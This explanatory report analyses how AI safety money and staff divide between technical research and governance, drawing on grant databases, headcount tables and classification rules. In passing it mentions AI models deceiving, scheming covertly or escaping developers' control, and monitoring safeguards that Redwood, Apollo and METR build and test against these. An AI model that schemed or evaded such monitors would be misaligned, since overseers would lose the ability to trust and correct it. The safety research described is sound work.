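# How AI safety funding and staff are divided between technical research and governance

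## The field, its funders and its size before 2023

AI safety aims to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including systems that could help someone make a biological weapon or that pursue aims their developers did not intend and cannot correct. Technical work in the field is research and engineering to make the AI systems themselves safe. Governance work includes research, advice, advocacy and official work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that govern AI. No official body publishes statistics on how money and staff divide between the two, so anyone estimating the split has to combine grant databases, staff lists and estimates published by funders and volunteers.

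The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a clear example of technical work. A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand. The team looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that match recognizable concepts, then strengthens or suppresses a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. If the method became reliable enough, an engineer could look for signs of deception inside a model instead of relying on its answers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab in Berkeley, works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). It also designs and tests safeguards in case alignment fails and a company ends up using a model it cannot trust. In one safeguard, a weaker, trusted model reads the code that the stronger model writes and passes the suspicious parts to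 a human.

On the governance side, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that began in Oxford, works out which models rules for AI developers should cover, what tests developers should run before release, and what they should have to report to a regulator. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund advises American legislators. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

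Some work is hard to classify as technical research or governance (tests of what models can do serve both researchers and regulators), and a good deal of money pays for neither directly. Fieldbuilding is the training, events, career support and shared offices that bring people into the field. The largest funder calls it capacity building. Under that heading, it invites applications for mentorship programs, coworking spaces, media, online infrastructure and career advice, among other things, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders that the grant platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. A fellowship may train an interpretability researcher or a legislative aide, so its budget can't be counted as technical or governance spending until someone finds out where its graduates went.

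### Who pays

Philanthropy is the part of the money that outsiders can see best, because several of the funders publish their grants.

The largest of these funders by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015. It also funds about a dozen other causes, and most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

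The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", does not distribute grants itself. Since 2019 it has collected applications, and a changing group of independent assessors has recommended amounts to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The amounts SFF publishes are these recommendations, which other bodies, such as charitable accounts and a sister company, pay out.

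These two sources overlap. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second SFF funder in 2026, the first time the fund had run a round for more than one donor. Both men also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant round that, according to Manifund, takes most of its design from SFF's. The number of listed funders can therefore grow while the number of donors behind them hardly changes.

Other philanthropic money comes through advisers and pooled funds. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for major donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants, though it also runs some funds. The Astralis Foundation pools contributions from more than a dozen donors in several countries and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made "AI resilience" one of its priority programs,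 but as of 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of the grants it was preparing under that program. Who provides the money matters especially for governance work, because a think tank that advises on how to regulate OpenAI has reason to care whether OpenAI's largest shareholders pay its salaries.

Some of these funders also pass money to one another, a practice known in the field as regranting. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that since September 2026 has also run the career-transition grants Coefficient Giving used to make itself. Manifund warns that regranting may cause its table to count some money twice, though it does not expect this to change the overall picture much.

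Governments employ researchers and make grants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has its own research staff and a fund for outside research, the Alignment Project. The fund's backers include the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a single grant may mix public, charitable and corporate money. AI companies also employ safety researchers and policy staff. Their spending on these staff may be a large part of all spending on AI safety, but it does not appear in any grant database, and outsiders largely have to estimate it from team sizes and salaries.

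### The starting point in 2022, and three shocks

At the beginning of 2022 the field was small, mostly technical and dependent on Open Philanthropy for funding. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that year that about three-quarters of the field's few hundred people worked in technical research. Many had come to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and particularly through its longtermist wing, which gives great weight to the distant future. Few governments employed anyone to think about severe risks from advanced AI, and governance researchers were largely writing for officials who had not yet asked for their advice.

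A second big funder, the Future Fund, arrived in February 2022. It was part of the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). AI safety received only part of this, because the fund supported anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects.

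*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that relays New York Times reporting, gives a much larger figure of more than $530 million, which FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was an investment in the company Anthropic. The other organizations together had about $30 million, which is also the sum the article says the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. The $530 million fairly reflects Bankman-Fried's interest in AI, but it overstates what the field's charities stood to lose.

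The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). Howcroft dates the resignation to the 11th, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, but Reynolds's article was already out that morning, so the 10th is more likely. The staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to keep its promises to grantees.

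Some recipients felt the effect immediately. Howcroft describes a doctoral student at Cambridge, Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started his course that October relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he found none and left on 1 February. People who had already received their grants worried that they might have to return them, since American bankruptcy law can require recipients to repay money that a company paid out in the 90 days before it filed. About a dozen grantees, with between $100,000 and $2 million each, had contacted one lawyer by April 2023. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many to wait.

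The collapse of FTX left the field with one dominant funder again, Open Philanthropy, and made that funder more selective. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that many more projects would turn to it if the FTX Foundation stopped paying. Open Philanthropy would then have to fund a lower percentage of them, and some grants that it would have made before might shrink or disappear. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, the organization invited grantees affected by the collapse to apply, but it guaranteed nothing and said it would judge them by the same standard as other applicants.

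It is hard to establish whether technical or governance work lost more. Howcroft's tally covers universities, where at least 20 researchers had grants of more than $100,000 each, but has little information on think tanks. Open Philanthropy's invitation to grantees listed "AI risk" as a single area, without separating technical work from governance.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy filing. Philanthropic money had just become scarcer when journalists, officials and legislators began to ask the questions that governance researchers had been preparing for. During 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on the most capable models, and in October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government.

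At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognized the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from advanced AI. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the same time. These institutes competed for technical researchers as well as policy staff, because they needed people who knew how to test models.

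Some of these bodies appear under former names in older sources. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and other people's tables usually list its earlier grants under that name.

### Why anyone would count

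A donor might use the split between technical research and governance to look for a funding gap. Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, which it judges by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts. It reasons that, all else equal, a dollar goes further where others give less. The same reasoning applies within AI safety, but all else may not be equal, because the costs of technical and governance work can differ widely. An interpretability experiment can use a lot of expensive computing time, whereas a policy brief mainly requires staff time. Governance work could therefore receive a small share of the money and still have most of what it can use. The existing split is only a rough guide to how much good the next dollar would do on each side, which is what the donor wants to know.

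For a person choosing a career, dollars matter less than colleagues and vacancies. A well-funded specialty may have far more applicants than posts, and a poorly funded one may be unable to hire anybody, however useful the work would be. A critic may instead want to check a claim that governance or technical research is neglected. Such claims are often weak because they may be out of date. One that was true in 2022 may have become false after the funding and new institutes of the following years.

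The field's size can be measured in money, people or organizations, and the results can differ considerably. A safety researcher at an AI company adds to the headcount but not to the grant total. In a list of organizations, a new institute with three employees counts the same as a government body with hundreds. Among funders, Manifund reports that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that started in 2023, has made more than 150 grants with a staff of about one full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time.

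Counting staff requires some judgment about shared staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, but puts the organization's total AI staff at 75 by including a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff who work across all causes.

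## Deciding what counts as technical and what counts as governance

Anyone totaling AI safety funding or staff must first classify each grant or person as technical or governance, and could plausibly use any of four rules. One is to sort by method, so that work is technical if it uses mathematics, engineering or experiments on models, and governance if it uses law, economics or political argument. Another is to sort by who will act on the result, so that a test built for a regulator is governance work even if a machine-learning engineer runs it. The third is to accept an organization's description of itself, and the fourth is to use the name of the funder's program that paid for the work.

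Classifying work by method is the easiest to check, because job titles and publications usually reveal the method, but it groups an engineer who works only for regulators with people who make models safer. Classifying by intended user is more useful to a donor who wants to know whether governments are getting enough help, but many results have several users. Self-description takes the least effort to collect, though it may change when an organization wants different recruits or donors. Grant databases often offer only program names, which reflect how the funder has arranged its own staff and cannot classify a civil servant or company employee whose salary no grant pays.

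The choice of rule doesn't change how most of the field is classified. The Centre for the Governance of AI counts as governance under any of the rules, and a university group that studies the inner workings of models counts as technical. The disputes concern a few kinds of work and perhaps a dozen organizations, but some of those organizations are among the largest in the field.

### Technical AI governance

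Some engineering exists only to make policy possible. A government that restricts where advanced chips may go needs a way to check where they are, and a treaty limiting the training of large models would need a way to check what a data center has been computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), the fullest catalogue of such work, includes both problems. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This work can show officials where they need to intervene, help them compare the options, or give them the means to enforce a rule. The paper's examples include watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Several governments have endorsed them, but it is unclear whether current methods would achieve what those governments want.

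Reuel and colleagues treat all technical AI governance work as part of AI governance. They separate it from safety and alignment research because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly. In effect, they classify the work by its intended user, since its methods are technical by definition.

The line between technical and governance work is less clear in some parts of the paper's catalogue, which has six headings, including assessment, verification and security. The security heading covers preventing the theft of models, building models that resist harmful modification, and machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Many safety researchers would consider all three part of their own field. The paper excludes work that directly improves safety or robustness unless it supports governance, so a method for making models tamper-resistant may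 fall inside or outside the definition depending on why someone built it. Two people could therefore apply the definition faithfully to the same papers and disagree on how many count as governance.

Funders use the category too. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, listed technical AI governance first among six subject areas. Its examples included model evaluations, rules and mechanisms for computing hardware, and cybersecurity for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A computer scientist with a grant from that program would count as technical if classified by method, but as governance if classified by program. Manifund's AI governance page lists a request by Gabe Mukobi, a co-author of the Reuel paper, for tuition support to do technical safety research "focused on empowering AI governance interventions".

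### Evaluators and government institutes

Evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, complicate the division most because the organizations that run them are large and have users in both technical research and governance.

METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its researchers measure what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. This work is technical if classified by method, but at least partly governance if classified by intended user, because METR publishes its results so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and it advises the European AI Office under contract. METR's staff page lists technical and policy staff under separate headings. Its policy publications include a comparison of twelve companies' safety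 policies and a list of questions that developers could answer about the risks of their models. Sorting by program does not help much here because no single program label covers METR's funding, which comes from a TED funding initiative, several foundations, pooled funds, UK AISI and donors who follow SFF's recommendations.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. It divides its staff into science, governance, monitoring and product, and operations, and it runs experiments with OpenAI and advises governments. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and would invest more in research, evaluations and governance while a separate team built products for monitoring AI agents. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it announced a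 Washington office that would help develop policy solutions, with further hiring for research, policy and national security later in the year. Counting all of Apollo as either technical or governance therefore misclassifies some of its staff, and would misclassify more of them if the policy team grows as planned.

UK AISI belongs to governance if work is classified by its intended user, since its tests inform officials, but most of its work is technical in method. It can't be classified by philanthropic program because it is a public body with its own budget. It describes itself as a government institute that does research, which fits either category.

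*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public headcount, lists technical and non-technical organizations separately and estimates the staff of each. It splits UK AISI between the two lists, with 50 FTEs in the technical list and 25 in the non-technical one. It puts all 10 FTEs of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the non-technical list, along with all 50 of the European AI Office. The American center also tests models, so part of the difference between the British and American entries comes from how McAleese classified them.

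Other organizations appear in both lists as well:

| Organization | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |

Splitting an organization's staff between the two lists makes sense as long as nobody is counted twice, but McAleese did not do this for every organization. Anthropic has 40 FTEs on the technical list and none on the non-technical list, although it employs policy staff. One commenter objected that the companies were treated unevenly, and McAleese agreed to add more of them to the non-technical list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is on both lists because it closed its technical program in 2024 and turned to advocacy. McAleese marked its technical entry as closed and added a non-technical one.

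Funding is also hard to classify. A dataset of AI safety grants and events that its compiler posted online in 2026 lists the budget of the British taskforce that became UK AISI under fieldbuilding, presumably because it paid for a new institution. It lists money for the EU AI Office and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes under evaluations. A reader who looked up evaluations would miss the founding budget of the British institute, which is known mainly for evaluations.

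### Security, forecasting, fieldbuilding and advocacy

Information security chiefly means stopping criminals or hostile states from stealing an advanced model. The work uses technical methods, and its first user is the company that owns the model, although a regulator may require it. Coefficient Giving has described it as both governance and technical work. Its governance request covered cybersecurity for model weights, but *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by its leaders Berger and Oehlsen, puts information security among technical safeguards, next to interpretability. McAleese's technical list includes five AI security organizations, with 21 FTEs between them. Palisade Research is a nonprofit, but others, such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI, are companies that sell security products, so a count based on philanthropic grants could leave them out.

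Forecasting is hard to classify because it is quantitative but does not make any AI system safer. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks trends in computing power and model performance. Its methods would suit a technical team, but its readers include officials, investors and companies. McAleese labels Epoch "forecasting" in both of his lists, so he can't have separated the 5 FTEs from the 20 by subject. The catalogue by Reuel and colleagues places predicting future AI developments under ecosystem monitoring, and therefore within governance. Before its change of name, Open Philanthropy treated forecasting as a separate focus area from AI. Forecasting also overlaps with evaluations. Open Philanthropy recommended $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute to define and forecast "tripwire" evaluations, which are tests whose results would signal a need for new precautions.

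Fieldbuilding can support either technical research or governance, so classifying it by method or intended user settles little. McAleese's technical list includes MATS, a research training program, with 20 FTEs, and two organizations that host researchers, Constellation with 18 and the London Initiative for AI Safety with 10. Yet when Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for a MATS cohort in the winter of 2024–25, it described the program as covering alignment, interpretability and governance. Classifying by the funder's program gives the clearest answer, since Coefficient Giving has long treated capacity building as a separate area. Other compilers have no such category. McAleese lists Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, and PIBBSS, which supports researchers from other disciplines, as technical, but both also appear on Manifund's AI governance page, near an appeal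 to expand an activist group.

Public advocacy is governance work by both method and intended user. About 79 of the 489 FTEs in McAleese's non-technical list are labeled "advocacy", including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. Some classifications are odd, though. The AI Futures Project is labeled "advocacy" although it is known for its forecasts, and Berger and Oehlsen group public awareness with evaluations instead of policy. A bigger problem is that a single governance total combines campaigners with policy researchers, so readers learn little from it about whether enough people are drafting legislation.

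### What funders' labels can settle

A funder's public program label is often too broad to show whether a grant is for technical or governance work. Open Philanthropy used one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", for a university project on computational complexity theory, a $37,000 grant to improve AI benchmarks, and $1,610,178 in general support for the policy group SeedAI.

A grant's program label shows who approved it, but the recipient's staff may include both engineers and lawyers. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a large American research organization, and a member of Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy team recommended the grant. RAND's president allocated the money to the organization's Technology and Security Policy Center. By program, this is clearly governance money. But RAND also does empirical work on AI risk. Berger and Oehlsen cite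 a RAND paper that found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack.

Researchers could apply to Open Philanthropy for funding for evaluations through several programs. Besides its governance request, Open Philanthropy published a call specifically about capability evaluations, arguing that they were not on track to play the role people expected. The governance request excluded proposals that better fit another active AI call. The program an applicant chose could therefore determine whether someone later compiling funding figures counted the project as governance.

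Automated labeling has the same problem. A model that tags grants from short descriptions has to draw the same boundaries as a human compiler, and users see only the resulting tags. *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that lets users break down AI safety funding by cause area. Manifund, which built it, warns that its cause-area tags are "mostly done by AI and may be inaccurate".

### How far the boundary can move the total

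McAleese's lists contain 604 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones, so 55 percent of the 1,093 are technical. The technical list's evaluations category consists of METR with 31 FTEs, Apollo with 19 and the technical part of UK AISI with 50. If a compiler sorts evaluations work by its intended user and moves those 100 FTEs to governance, the technical share falls to 46 percent.

A compiler who sorts by method could also count Epoch AI's 20 non-technical FTEs as doing technical analysis and the 10 at the American center as testing models, which would raise the technical share to 58 percent. The table also shows the split with evaluations and fieldbuilding as separate categories. The fieldbuilding category includes only MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety.

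| Treatment of McAleese's lists | Technical | Governance | Evaluations | Fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 604 (55%) | 489 (45%) | – | – |
| Evaluators moved to governance | 504 (46%) | 589 (54%) | – | – |
| Epoch AI and the American center moved to technical | 634 (58%) | 459 (42%) | – | – |
| Evaluations separate | 504 (46%) | 489 (45%) | 100 (9%) | – |
| Evaluations and fieldbuilding separate | 456 (42%) | 489 (45%) | 100 (9%) | 48 (4%) |

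Which side has more people on these lists depends on whether evaluators count as technical or governance staff. Moving them to governance does not show that governance is really the larger side, because the move doesn't change what they can do. An engineer who runs tests at METR still cannot fill a vacancy for a lawyer. The transfer is also crude. It counts everyone at METR and Apollo as an evaluator, including their policy and operations staff, and it counts all 50 technical people at UK AISI as working for regulators, although the institute also supports alignment research. The calculation also doesn't measure funding.

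The boundary's effect should be compared with that of the lists' other weaknesses. McAleese estimated the numbers from web searches and organizations' websites. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI, and that much of this was technical evaluation with policy advice based on it. Cutting the centre's entry to a quarter would raise the technical share by only about one percentage point, compared with the nine points that depend on how evaluators are classified. If several other broad institutes have similarly inflated entries, as the employee expected, the combined correction would be larger.

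### Choosing categories for a careful count

A two-way split is easy to compare with the older estimates, most of which use one, but it hides the most disputed work inside whichever total the compiler prefers. A separate evaluations category makes that work visible, and on McAleese's numbers it leaves technical and governance work almost level. Adding a fieldbuilding category puts governance slightly ahead. Neither result is exact, because the table's counts of 100 evaluators and 48 fieldbuilders are probably too low. It still counts the evaluators at the American center and the Leverhulme Centre under governance, and Apart Research's 30 FTEs under technical work.

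Adding categories also creates more borderline cases. A MATS trainee who designs a test for UK AISI, for example, could fit three of the four columns. Some schemes cannot be converted into a technical and governance split. Berger and Oehlsen divide Coefficient Giving's AI work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes evaluations, forecasting and journalism, while safeguards include both interpretability research and proposals for legislation. This division suits a funder that wants to know what its grants are for, but a total for safeguards would not show how much went to engineers and how much to policy staff.

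Four categories are probably the best compromise for a careful count: technical work, governance, evaluations and fieldbuilding. The compiler should sort people by method, since outsiders can check it, and record the intended user of their work in a separate column so that readers can pick out technical AI governance. If an organization publishes a list of its teams, as METR and Apollo do, the compiler can divide its staff between categories. Fieldbuilding should stay separate unless there are figures on where graduates of its programs went, and campaigners should have their own line within governance.

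For comparison with older estimates, the compiler can still calculate a two-way split, once counting evaluations as technical and once counting them as governance. On McAleese's numbers, the technical share would then be 46 to 55 percent, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting either figure alone. Anyone measuring change over time also has to apply the same rule to every year. Otherwise, reclassifying UK AISI's technical staff between editions would make it look as if 50 people had changed fields.

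## Turning a list of grants into yearly figures

After sorting grants into technical work, governance, evaluations and fieldbuilding, a compiler has to work out how much money belongs to each year. The steps are to obtain a list, fix a rule for dates, spread grants that cover several years, remove money that appears twice, estimate what is missing, and report the result as a range. Several of the errors in this process usually push the total in a known direction, which helps readers even if the size of the errors is unknown.

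### The list and its dates

Coefficient Giving keeps a database for each of its funds, and SFF publishes a table for each round. Manifund's database, Trace, combines these with tax filings, recipients' own disclosures and other lists, and anyone can download the result. Compilers should record the download date because the total changes. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in the database in August 2026, and Manifund reported $3.5 billion on 1 November. The download also includes animal welfare grants from Coefficient Giving's records, so a total will be too high unless it is filtered by cause.

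A grant has several possible dates. Coefficient Giving first approves a grant conditionally, then formally after some paperwork, and then recommends it to a funding partner. The wait for payment varies by grant, according to the organization's *Public Frequently Asked Questions*. A grant approved in December and paid in February could therefore count toward either year.

Grants are approved before they are paid, so when giving is growing, a year's approvals total more than its payments. The gap can be large. The OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by late September 2026 but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund relays. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also reports commitments, including $351 million for technical work, security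 and fieldbuilding in 2025. Adding one funder's commitments to another's payments exaggerates the first funder's share. Payments are the better measure of what organizations could spend in a year, and commitments of what funders decided.

Recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) need a separate rule because they may never become payments. In *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), $9.71 million of the $34.33 million is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Counting the whole sum as paid may overstate the year by up to 28 percent of the recommended total. The recommendations can also understate the year by a smaller amount, because SFF makes "speculation grants" before a round ends, and some are larger than the final recommendation. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had a recommendation of $289,000 but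 had already been awarded $433,911. Such excesses add $0.59 million to the round.

### Spreading grants over several years

Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, is $28.7 million over three years. A compiler can record $28.7 million in 2025 and nothing afterward, or about $9.6 million in each of three years. Other large grants raise the same choice:

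| Recipient | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | 3 years | $9.6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million | 3 years | $8.5 million |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | 2 years | over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |

Spreading a grant over months is more exact than dividing it by years. If a grant of *A* dollars lasts *D* months and *m* of those months fall in a given year, that year receives *A* × *m* ÷ *D*. The Gates Foundation (2021), which works mainly on global health and development, publishes each grant's committed amount, date and duration in months. One of its grants was $301,536 for 14 months from September 2021. If the grant is counted from the start of September, about $86,000 belongs to 2021 and $215,000 to 2022.

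Durations are harder to find for AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy often gave them in its grant summaries, as with $1.7 million over three years for FAR.AI's coworking hub. But it stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. For later grants, a compiler may have to look for the duration in an announcement by the funder or recipient.

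Recording the whole commitment in its first year overstates current spending when commitments are rising. Suppose a funder makes only three-year grants, starts them all in January and doubles its commitments every year. If each grant is spread evenly over its three years, the total for a year is one-third of that year's commitments plus one-third of the commitments from each of the previous two years. This is 58 percent of that year's commitments. If the funder later makes fewer grants, spending will stay high for a while after commitments fall. Spreading grants also requires data from before the first year covered, since a table starting in 2023 would be too low at the beginning if it left out three-year grants from 2021 and 2022.

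The choice can change the technical share as well as the total. Redwood is a technical lab, while Epoch AI could count as governance if a compiler classified it by who uses its work. Redwood has 51 percent of the money committed in the two grants, but 61 percent of the money for a year when both are running, because its grant is shorter. After Redwood's two-year grant ends, its share drops to zero unless it receives a new one, and readers could mistake that drop for a change in the funder's priorities.

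Conditional grants are harder to spread over years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the organization needs. The announcement gives no period, so any yearly figure for this grant requires a guess. Until Resolution meets the conditions, a careful compiler would record the total commitment as a range from $108 million to $160 million.

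### Removing money counted twice

Adding up funders' totals counts regranted money twice and makes the field look richer than it is, so the compiler subtracts transfers between the listed funders. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gave an estimated $15 million in 2025, of which $1.75 million passed through Manifund's platform. Manifund's own total for the year was about $5.9 million. Together, the two moved about $19.2 million, not $20.9 million. The subtracted amount is a small share of the combined total but 30 percent of Manifund's.

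The overlap between Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact is harder to measure. BlueDot received its $25.6 million grant as general support, which it may spend on any of its work, including training. By 1 November 2026 it had made $9.15 million in grants of its own, and its chief executive said it had raised $71 million in total. Outsiders can't tell which donors' money paid for which grants, so the overlap is between zero and $9.15 million, and the compiler should carry that range into the final total.

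The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, shows how the same money can appear in several lists. The fund was due to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, according to the launch post *Lightcone Commons*. *Closing the LTFF* explains that when several funders in that round support one project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so a compiler who enters the full grant under each funder would count it several times. LTFF had also received money from the same circle of donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $564,000 for it in the second half of 2023, and LTFF's grants database could include grants it made with that money.

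That SFF round's $21.29 million total includes $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose largest funder was also Tallinn. Adding a list of Lightspeed grants to the SFF total would count the $9.62 million twice. In SFF's table, the amounts in parentheses are usually part of the recommendation beside them. For example, the table shows $490,000 in both places for Apollo Research, but both entries describe the same grant.

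The same grant can also appear under different names. Many small projects have no legal entity and receive money through another charity. In SFF's 2025 list, half of the money for the Eisenstat Research Program goes through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is paid through Rethink Priorities. A tax filing may name only the charity, so a program that matches records by recipient could count the grant twice. It could also classify a research project as advocacy because of the charity that handles its money.

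Pooled funds need the same check. UK AISI puts the Alignment Project at £27 million, but no public list shows how much each backer gave. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If those donors publish their own gifts, a compiler has to match them against Coefficient Giving's list.

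Double counting matters less for the field's total than for small funders' figures. Even if Coefficient Giving funded all of BlueDot's expected 2026 grants, those grants, AISTOF's grants through Manifund and LTFF's $2 million would together make up less than 1 percent of the giving in Manifund's table for that year.

Dividing funding between technical research and governance often requires tracing the money further than calculating the total does. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million to FAR.AI for grants to other researchers. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* reproduces the grant description, which limits the money to technical AI safety, so the compiler can classify it without knowing the final recipients. A transfer with no such limit has to stay unclassified until its final recipients are known.

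### Estimating what is missing

A funder's list can be incomplete because some grants are added late or never. Coefficient Giving usually adds an entry within a few months of making a grant, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it, so totals for the latest year are usually too low. On 1 November 2026, the database for its main AI fund listed $240.6 million for that year. It did not include $160 million for Resolution, which Resolution had announced in July, more than $70 million for Redwood, or $10 million for an institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. These three omissions also total about $240 million, and all are for technical work, so the database alone would have greatly understated technical funding that year.

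Grants that are never published may distort the split in the other direction. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* listed safety, privacy and impact as reasons for withholding a grant. It gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the publicity to prepare. That reason applies to campaigners and policy groups far more often than to interpretability labs, so published lists probably understate governance funding, though nobody outside the organization can say by how much. Waiting won't make these grants appear, unlike the technical grants missing in November 2026.

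Funders also change old entries. Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks, showed $97.0 million for 2025 in mid-September 2026 and $85.0 million two weeks later. Manifund infers that Coefficient Giving sometimes re-dates or reclassifies grants. If it moved grants to another year, the field's total over several years would stay the same. If it moved them to another fund, a compiler who downloaded the two funds' lists on different days could miss them or count them twice. SFF's 2026 total also fell after publication, from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. Compilers can guard against such changes by downloading every list on the same day and keeping a copy.

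One way to estimate missing grants is to compare a funder's stated total with the sum of its public entries. Coefficient Giving's stated total for 2025, $351 million, is $26.7 million more than its database shows for its main AI fund, but this gap doesn't measure missing grants because the two figures cover different work and some fieldbuilding may be in another fund. The comparison is cleaner for LTFF. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the launch post for LTFF's successor, reports more than 820 grants and just under $35 million since 2017, whereas the public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million. A payout chart on the fund's site shows a total of $35.5 million, so about 14 percent is missing from the database. The database and chart agree exactly for 2025, so raising every year's database figure by the 16 percent needed to match the chart's total would make the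 2025 figure too high.

Sometimes the compiler has only a lump sum. Trace estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million since it started but itemizes only 9 percent of it. It is safer to include the rest in the total and mark its type as unknown, because leaving it out would understate the total, and dividing it in the same proportions as the itemized grants would assume that those grants are typical.

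Extending part of a year to a full year also tends to produce a figure that is too low for a growing funder and too high for a shrinking one. Manifund estimated BlueDot's 2026 grants at $11 million by extending ten months of giving to twelve. But BlueDot was growing, and had made $1.18 million in grants in the 17 days before the count. At that rate, it would finish the year at about $13.4 million.

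### General support and the range

General support grants prevent an exact split between technical research and governance, even if a compiler has every grant and date. Almost all of SFF's 2025 recommendations are for general support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how such money can fund more technical researchers, a new technical governance division, fellowships and events. Only FAR.AI knows how much it spends on each. Even its accounts would not show what one donor's grant achieved, because a grant for research may free other money for policy work.

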